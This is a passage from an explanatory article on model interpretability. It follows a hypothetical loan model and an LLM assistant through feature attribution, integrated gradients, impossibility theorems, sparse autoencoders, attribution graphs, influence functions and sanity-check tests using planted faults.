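For the first use, they trained a model on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly this amount.

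Both conventions have drawbacks. The interventional one runs the model on applicants who couldn't exist, and the model may behave erratically on them because its training data contained no such cases. The conditional one requires estimating how every set of features depends on every other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as a non-trivial modelling problem. Developers also can't tell from the software's name which convention it uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to the interventional convention. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was better than the definition and warned others not to "improve" it.

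Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. At the lender, even one line stating the convention and the comparison population would stop a colleague from reading a conditional credit as proof that the model uses the postcode.

Neither convention shows what causes people to default. An "intervention" here changes only a number in the model's input, not the applicant's circumstances. In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Tracy Frey also warned customers that the product's attributions reflect patterns the model found and "don't reveal any fundamental relationships" in the data or population.

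Retraining can also change SHAP's feature rankings when features are correlated. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a developer who retrains a loan model 20 times with different random seeds can find that SHAP ranks income as the top driver in about half of the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. SHAP computes the Shapley values correctly each time, but the models differ. If the developer reports after one run that income is the main driver, her claim describes only that model and may not hold after the next retraining.

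### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow another approach, because software can efficiently compute their gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. But the gradient at the applicant's own data can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

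Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-topped example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, the full change in output. In general, the credits sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than an exact Shapley calculation on an image.

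The developer still has to choose the baseline. A black image is a common choice for pictures, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. An applicant with zero income and zero debt is very unusual, and comparing a borrower with that applicant answers a different question from comparing the same borrower with the average one.

Integrated gradients can also disagree with Shapley values when both use the same baseline. Suppose a lender offers an applicant the smaller of the amounts that her income and her collateral support. Her income supports £1,000 and her collateral supports £3,000, so the offer is £1,000. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give all £1,000 of credit to income, because income supports the smaller amount at every point on the path between the baseline and her actual amounts. Shapley values give £500 to each, because the offer would be zero if either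 were missing. Sundararajan and colleagues give an abstract version of this case and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

They also argued that integrated gradients are the natural choice among methods of this type because it is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers four new sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore each have a valid uniqueness theorem, which leaves a developer with no mathematical reason to prefer the £1,000 figure to the £500 one.

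### Counterfactual edits and error analysis

A counterfactual edit is a change to an input that changes the decision. The What-If Tool lets a developer alter an application and see the new score, or find the most similar applicant who got the opposite result. If two applicants differ only in postcode and the model approves only one, the developer has direct evidence that the postcode matters for this pair, without having to interpret the credit an attribution method gives it.

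A decision usually has more than one counterfactual, though. An applicant might get her loan by earning £2,000 more, owing £1,500 less or being ten years older, and the software needs some measure of distance to decide which change is smallest. The developer also has to rule out changes that applicants can't make, such as to their age.

For error analysis, Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox fits a decision tree to the model's mistakes, dividing the data into slices with high and low error rates. A developer might learn that the model is wrong about 6% of all applicants but 30% of self-employed applicants in one district. She would still have to find out why the model fails on that group.

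This search can find slices that look bad only by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% in every slice, and the developer examines 200 slices of 20 applicants each. Each slice has about a 1.6% chance of containing at least four errors, so she should expect about three slices with an apparent error rate of 20% or more. She should check any bad slice on fresh data before trying to fix it.

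### What the impossibility theorems prove

Developers usually want to use feature attributions to predict how a model would behave if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for a large class of methods and models, attributions can't reliably predict this.

They set the problem up as a test. The developer sees only the attributions for one applicant and has to choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the score rises with income near this applicant" and "the score falls". Her performance is the probability that she chooses correctly, in the worst case over all the models that fit each description. The theorem needs four conditions:

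- The method is complete, so the credits sum to the model's output minus its average over a baseline population.
- The method is linear in a particular sense: if the model merely adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the developer is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

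Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of reasonable size meet the last. Under these conditions, her success rates on the two descriptions, called sensitivity and specificity, can't add up to more than one. She could do just as well by ignoring the attributions and flipping a coin.

The reason is easiest to see when a model has only one feature, such as income. Completeness then forces income's credit to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If two models both give her 0.6 and both average 0.4 over the population, income gets a credit of 0.2 in each. But near her income, one model's score can rise with income while the other's falls, as long as their scores at other incomes keep both averages at 0.4. She therefore can't use the credit to tell the two models apart.

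A positive credit for income therefore doesn't show that earning more would raise the score, so the lender shouldn't rely on these credits alone to advise rejected applicants. It also shouldn't rely on them alone to rule out the postcode fault, because the model may use the postcode even when its credit is zero.

The theorem describes the worst case over every model in a huge class, so it doesn't show how often real training produces such models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for a family of very simple polynomial models, under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the credit is wrong more than a quarter of the time on average. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on almost all of their tasks. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of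 the tabular data but no better on images.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits what a developer can infer from attributions, and she can escape it by testing the behaviour she cares about. To find out whether the score depends on a feature, she can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. With $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability of at least

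$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough to detect the effect about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features she varies together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. That is feasible for a loan model, but varying every pixel of a photograph would take far too many queries.

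The developer at the lender doesn't need to suspect the postcode beforehand, because with only 30 columns she can swap the values in each one. Single swaps could still miss the fault if the model lowers the score whenever either the postcode or the area code indicates the district, since changing one would leave the other in place. She would then have to swap the values in pairs of columns, and there are only 435 pairs.

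Treating related features as a group may help with attribution too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups instead of individual features. It proves a separate impossibility result, showing that credits for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. A single credit for "location" would avoid the arbitrary split between postcode and area code. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would still apply, because they extend it to groups of features.

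### Whether to explain a model or replace it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should stop relying on post-hoc explanations for decisions such as loans and bail. An explanation that matched the model on every input would make the original model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the reader generally doesn't know which ones. Rudin prefers models that are interpretable by design, and she denies that they are usually much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns.

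Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They built SHAP to explain complex models because these often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets, and a lender that gives up accuracy will refuse some people who would have repaid. But *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) compares LIME, SHAP and a gradient method and concludes that adopting them may be worse than using no explanation method, partly because people trust explanations that are wrong.

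Rudin's argument seems to me the stronger one in the lender's case. The developer can train an additive model alongside the complex one and measure how much accuracy, if any, she would lose by choosing the more readable model. She should leave the closed branch's records out of the comparison, though, because the complex model might exploit them more thoroughly.

A readable model would still learn the bad postcode pattern from those records, but she could see the pattern in a graph and remove it without first checking whether the graph is faithful to the model. This advantage shrinks as the model grows, since few people could check a scorecard with 400 lines.

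The reply about scale is much harder to answer. An additive model of a photograph would have a separate curve for each pixel, and no single pixel means anything by itself. Nobody has an additive model that can write a working program or hold a conversation, so a developer who needs those abilities has to study a large model instead, and its billions of parameters require different tools.

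## How the shared tools for large language models work

Suppose the lender adds an assistant built on a language model. The assistant looks up an applicant's credit record through a software tool, then writes her a letter about the decision. One letter wrongly says that the applicant missed a payment. Feature attribution worked on the loan model by dividing up a single score, but a letter has no single score. The model produces it one token at a time, and each token has its own attributions. With 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the developer gets 600,000 attributions, plus those from the letter's earlier words to its later ones. Much of the attribution for "payment" would probably go to "missed", which is correct but doesn't help the developer find the cause of the error.

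The error may also have occurred several steps earlier. If a faulty search query led the assistant to retrieve a different person's record, that record became part of the input. An attribution method would correctly show that the letter depends on the record, but not that the query was wrong. Attribution to the input also leaves out steps inside the model. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight", but input attribution can't show the role of "spider" because the word isn't in the prompt.

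Google's main toolkit for this work, the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* from its PAIR research group, can reduce the credits to a manageable number. LIT is a visual tool for examining models of text, images and tables. A developer can select the sentence about the missed payment and see how much each word, sentence or paragraph of the prompt contributed to it. Instead of 2,000 numbers per token, she might get 20 for the whole sentence, with the retrieved record ranked highest. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the tool to people who write prompts. It suits that job well, but it doesn't show what the model did between the prompt and the letter.

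### Access to the model's internal activity

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The values at a given layer are called activations. Most of the newer tools read or change these activations.

TransformerLens is an open-source library that gives developers this access. Earlier versions rebuilt each model inside the library, which could introduce bugs, so a researcher might end up explaining a copy that behaved differently from the original. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that wraps the original model instead. The new version also leaves the model's weights as published, whereas the old default adjusted them on loading, so a developer repeating an older analysis may need to switch the adjustments back on.

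Other projects supply tools for analysis. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides trained networks that translate the activations of Google's Gemma 3 models into more readable features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that traces how such features lead to an output. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project in collaboration with Decode Research, and Anthropic released the library. Neuronpedia is an open-source platform where people can use many of these tools in a browser.

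| Tool | Released by | Models covered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | Google | Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and others |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Open-source maintainers | About 9,000 open models |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic and Decode Research | Gemma 2 (2B), Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen 3 up to 14B, GPT-OSS (20B) |
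| Neuronpedia | Open-source platform | Varies by tool |

Apart from LIT, these tools need a model whose weights are public. If the lender rents its assistant from a company that keeps the weights secret, its developer can't use them, and only the supplier can examine the model's internals. Developers installing circuit-tracer may also get different code than they expect, because version 0.5.0 on the standard Python package index comes from a fork (a separately maintained copy), not from the repository that Hanna and colleagues ask people to cite.

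### Probes and steering

A linear probe is the simplest way to read a property off the activations. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the assistant's model represents that an applicant lives in the closed branch's district. She runs the model on 1,000 files, half of them from the district, and records the activation $x$ for each. She then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

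$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for files from the district and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe is right on 98% of new files, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. But the model may never use it. The probe could also have learned something that merely accompanies the district, such as the closed branch's style of record-keeping.

Steering changes the activation and so tests for use. The developer picks a direction $v$, often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, and replaces $x$ with

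$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

while the model runs. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. If weakening the district direction changes the letters, the model responds to something along that direction. She can also use steering for control, although prompting often does this better. She has to choose $\alpha$ by trial, because a small value may have no effect and a large one can push the activation far outside anything the model met in training.

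### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a developer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of many, which gives her a list to browse. If $x$ is the activation and $z$ holds the features, the network computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

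Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the strength of that direction in $x$. In Gemma Scope 2, $\sigma$ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The basic training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. A larger $\lambda$ results in fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues mainly used a variant trained toward a target number of active features. Their autoencoders have between about 16,000 and a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once.

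This trade-off can discard a feature the developer needs. Suppose an activation contains two features in perpendicular directions, with strengths 2 and 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Keeping both gives no error and a penalty of 0.2. Dropping the weak one gives an error of 0.3² = 0.09 and a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 0.19. Training therefore favours dropping it, even if it represents the applicant's district and has a large effect on the letter. To address this, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their autoencoders with an extra term that penalises changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

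The features also come without names. To label one, McDougall and colleagues show a language model passages that activate the feature and passages that don't, and ask it for an explanation. They then test whether a model given only that explanation can pick out the activating passages from a shuffled list. A label such as "overdue debts" is therefore still a hypothesis, though it has passed this one test.

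McDougall and colleagues write that researchers don't agree on a reliable way to measure an autoencoder's quality. They also acknowledge that autoencoders introduce errors and miss features that wider ones capture, and that a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into several narrow features in a larger one. The number of features therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, so a developer shouldn't assume that the list matches the concepts the model uses. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in real tasks, such as debugging strange behaviour.

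### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Sparse autoencoders show which features are active at one point in the model. Attribution graphs connect features across layers. They rely on a related network called a transcoder, which predicts the output of one of the model's components, the MLP, from that component's input. (An MLP processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens.) If the software holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is then

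$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. A source with activation 5 and a weight of 0.4 adds 2 to its target.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether it had worked out the state on the way. In outline, the analysis ran as follows:

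1. The software ran the prompt and recorded every active feature.
2. It computed the contributions between features and from features to the output, then removed the least important ones. By default, circuit-tracer keeps the features that account for 80% of the total influence.
3. The researchers read the remaining features and grouped similar ones. "Dallas" led to a group about Texas, "capital" led to a group that promotes naming a capital, and both fed a group that promotes "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.
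4. They suppressed the Texas group and activated features for California, taken from another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last step, the intervention, matters most because it tests the real model. The graph describes a substitute built from transcoders, so the path through Texas was only a hypothesis. The intervention confirmed that the real model used the state to choose the city. The direct path suggests that the model also relied partly on a plain association between Dallas and Austin.

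Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, so this figure isn't a success rate for ordinary use. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation, and Anthropic writes that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps the model took. Whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct appears as error nodes, which can influence the output without a developer being able to tell what they represent.

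A graph that holds attention fixed can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs that include attention, built with a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The new nodes list the pairs of features that made the model attend from one position to another. At the time of the post, Neuronpedia offered these graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, a model far smaller than most commercial assistants.

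### Verbalizable representations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the internal representations that a model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a trained dictionary. It asks how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer at the same token or any later one. For one prompt the answer is a matrix of derivatives, and the researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

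$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output across many contexts. The logit lens, an older method, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the final step directly. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier layers.

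With the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers exchange it for "ant". Let $V$ hold the vectors for the two words and let $c$ hold the activation's coordinates along them. The new activation is

$$h' = h + V\bigl(\text{swap}(c) - c\bigr)$$

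If the coordinates were 5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap would subtract 4.5 times the "spider" vector and add 4.5 times the "ant" vector, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such two-step questions with random substitutes, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the "ant" vector might itself partly encode "6", the researchers also tried swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which is good evidence that the model used the animal before it had the number.

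They also tested whether these word vectors affect the model's answer more than the rest of the activation does. They built an independent representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, then split it into a part that the lens vectors can express and a remainder. The lens part typically held 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens part in later layers. Scoring explanations by how much of the activation they reconstruct would therefore rank the remainder above the lens part, even though the lens part had more effect on the answer.

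Another experiment shows that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the information the probe finds. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in the activations in every case, so a developer who only read the activations could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on it every time.

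The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the model. The swap is also unreliable for some subjects. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, it produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap worked best on country names and badly on number words. The model may handle small numbers some other way, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

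The results come mainly from Anthropic researchers working on Anthropic's models. Outsiders can test the lens because Neuronpedia now hosts it, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and developers don't need one to use the lens.

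A related method, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, trains a model to describe its own activations in plain-language sentences instead of words. A second network tries to rebuild each activation from its description, so the method is tested by reconstruction, as a sparse autoencoder is. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers versions for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion, each at one layer. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but a description could contain a false detail and still carry enough information to rebuild the activation.

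### Tracing a fault through attention

Google suggests that developers can find a bug by tracing a model's values to its attention on particular data or features. Attention weights are tempting evidence because the model already computes them. For each token, the weights divide influence among all earlier tokens in shares that sum to one. If the assistant put 60% of its weight on "arrears" while writing "missed", that would seem to explain the word choice.

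Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often don't explain a model's prediction. They studied smaller networks that classified text and answered questions, and found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of removing it. They could also find a very different set of weights for the same input that left the prediction almost unchanged, so neither set seems to be *the* reason for the prediction.

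Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights invented after training for one input don't amount to another model that anyone could have trained, because training shapes attention together with the rest of the model. They instead trained complete alternative models, and found that a simple network guided by the original attention weights did better than one guided by the alternatives. The original weights therefore contained information about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one wants from an explanation, since a plausible account needn't be the only possible one.

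The reply supports using attention as a clue, but the developer needs to know the cause, so Jain and Wallace's objection still applies. The problem is worse in large language models. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token, and she can probably find one that supports any explanation. By the middle layers, the position of the word "arrears" also holds information from the words before it, so attention to that position may not be attention to that word. It would be better to block the attention from "missed" to "arrears" and see whether the letter changes.

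### Tracing a fault to the training data

The earlier copy of Google's advice, *Fairness Interpretability Privacy Security*, describes an AI system as best understood through its training data, its training process and the resulting model. Training-data attribution is meant to make this practical by estimating which examples shaped an answer. It relies on estimates because measuring an example's effect directly would mean retraining the model without it and comparing the results, which is infeasible to repeat for each of billions of documents.

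Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "missed a payment", let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a training example $z$, and let $\theta$ be the parameters. Giving $z$ slightly more weight in training changes $f$ at a rate of approximately

$$-\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The first factor gives the sensitivity of the answer to the parameters, $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and the last factor gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have 10¹⁸ entries, so the software has to approximate it.

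In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the most influential documents tended to share words with the answer, while in larger ones they were more often related by theme. Influence fell to nearly zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases. These findings help explain how models generalise, but they don't establish that deleting the most influential documents would repair a particular fault.

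There are reasons to doubt that it would. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that for neural networks the estimates often match retraining from scratch poorly. They better match the effect of adjusting the trained model while keeping it close to its original state. Redundant data is also a problem. If 500 documents contain the same false statement, deleting any one may change nothing, so each can look harmless. The closed branch's loans would cause the same problem, since the model would learn the same pattern from thousands of them.

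OLMoTrace (2025), a simpler tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. The search takes seconds, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output, and the search misses sources that the model paraphrased.

Developers can sometimes trace a fault to the training data in another way. Anthropic reports doing this with natural language autoencoders when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. This required access to both the model's activations and its training data. The lender has both for its loan model but neither for an assistant it rents. Even most models with public weights come without their training data.

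## Tests of explanation methods on models with planted faults

A developer who runs an explanation tool on her own model usually can't check the result. If the tool attributes a low score mainly to the postcode, she can't tell whether that is true, because she ran the tool to find out. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault. They train a model with a known bug, confirm that the bug changes its predictions, run the explanation method and see whether the output reveals the bug. They also need to run the method on a sound model to check that it doesn't report the same bug there.

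Checking whether an explanation method reveals a planted fault is a much stronger test than judging whether its explanations look plausible. People tend to find an explanation plausible when it names the features they would have used themselves, but a faulty model relies on other features. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated the danger of judging by plausibility with an edge detector, a standard routine that outlines the objects in a picture. The routine involves no trained model, yet its outlines looked strikingly like the output of some explanation methods and covered the parts of the picture that a classifier might sensibly use.

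### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

A saliency map shows how much credit an attribution method gives each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues, a team based largely at Google, reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a model unless it depends on what the model has learned, so they devised two sanity checks.

In the first check, the researchers replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The largest network, Inception v3, classifies photographs, and they randomised it in 17 stages. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In the second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the labels it memorised had nothing to do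 with the pictures. In both checks, the researchers compared the new maps with those from a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the researchers destroyed the network's weights. With shuffled labels the maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a developer could easily have taken one for a map of a working model.

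In the integrated gradients map, a person could still make out the bird after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the credits had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map, counting signs, fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero credit from any model, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map even if the gradients are random.

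### Replies to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, and a trained network's map should too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model.

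Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the correct saliency map would differ from a random network's. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs on an untrained network but only the espresso on the trained one. Plain gradients did the same. They accept that a debugging method must depend on the model, but they worry that with well-chosen tasks, the check comparing trained and untrained networks becomes so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from mediocre ones.

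Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the measurement itself. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, the index includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

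where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose a method outputs pure noise with a variance of 1, and $C_2$ is 0.01. The covariance is zero, so the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The sanity check rewards low similarity, so this worthless method would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

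Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers of a network can leave much of its behaviour intact. In one popular type of network, connections that skip over layers carry the signal past those layers, and the outputs before and after randomisation remain correlated, so a faithful map should stay similar too. In another test, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers according to fixed rules. Some of the researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but the argument about noise is a proof and doesn't depend on who made it.

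*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, but that results also vary with the randomisation technique. In light of these replies, a developer has good reason to distrust a method if its map doesn't change when the model's behaviour has changed completely, but a map that does change may still be wrong. Some researchers continue to treat a change as evidence that the map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight check to a new vision model and takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model really sees, although noise would also have produced low similarity.

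### Four bugs and fifteen methods

Nobody deploys a model with entirely random weights, so the sanity checks provide little evidence about more ordinary bugs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in the training data, the model and the inputs it receives in use. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For the data bugs, they used a small network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

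| Planted fault | How the researchers planted it | What the maps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The background received credit |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels on 10% of the training images | Very little; the maps closely resembled those from a correctly labelled model (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Damaged weights | Randomised a trained photograph classifier from the top layer down | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods missed damage to the higher layers |
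| Wrong kind of input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on digits, animals or general photographs | Maps often looked normal, although most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

The researchers first confirmed that their network had the background fault. The network was right 97% of the time on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them.

The methods' scores for detecting this fault depended on the standard of comparison. Against a strict mask that assigned all importance to the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a relaxed standard, which weighted the mask by each method's own map of the empty background. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 on the strict standard and 0.98 on the relaxed one. It is fair to say that most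 of the methods can reveal a spurious background, but the relaxed scores are higher partly because they compare each method's output with another of its own maps.

Wrong labels are a common fault in real data, and the maps were nearly useless for finding them. A map shows where in the picture the evidence is, so when a network wrongly classifies a dog as a bird, the map may still highlight the dog.

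In the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and maps from one of three explanation methods, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model with spurious backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

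The testers rejected the models with the other three faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason. The researchers caution that dog breeds may be a special case, because many people can spot a wrong breed themselves. People without medical training would find it harder to spot a wrong prediction about an X-ray, and might rely on the maps more.

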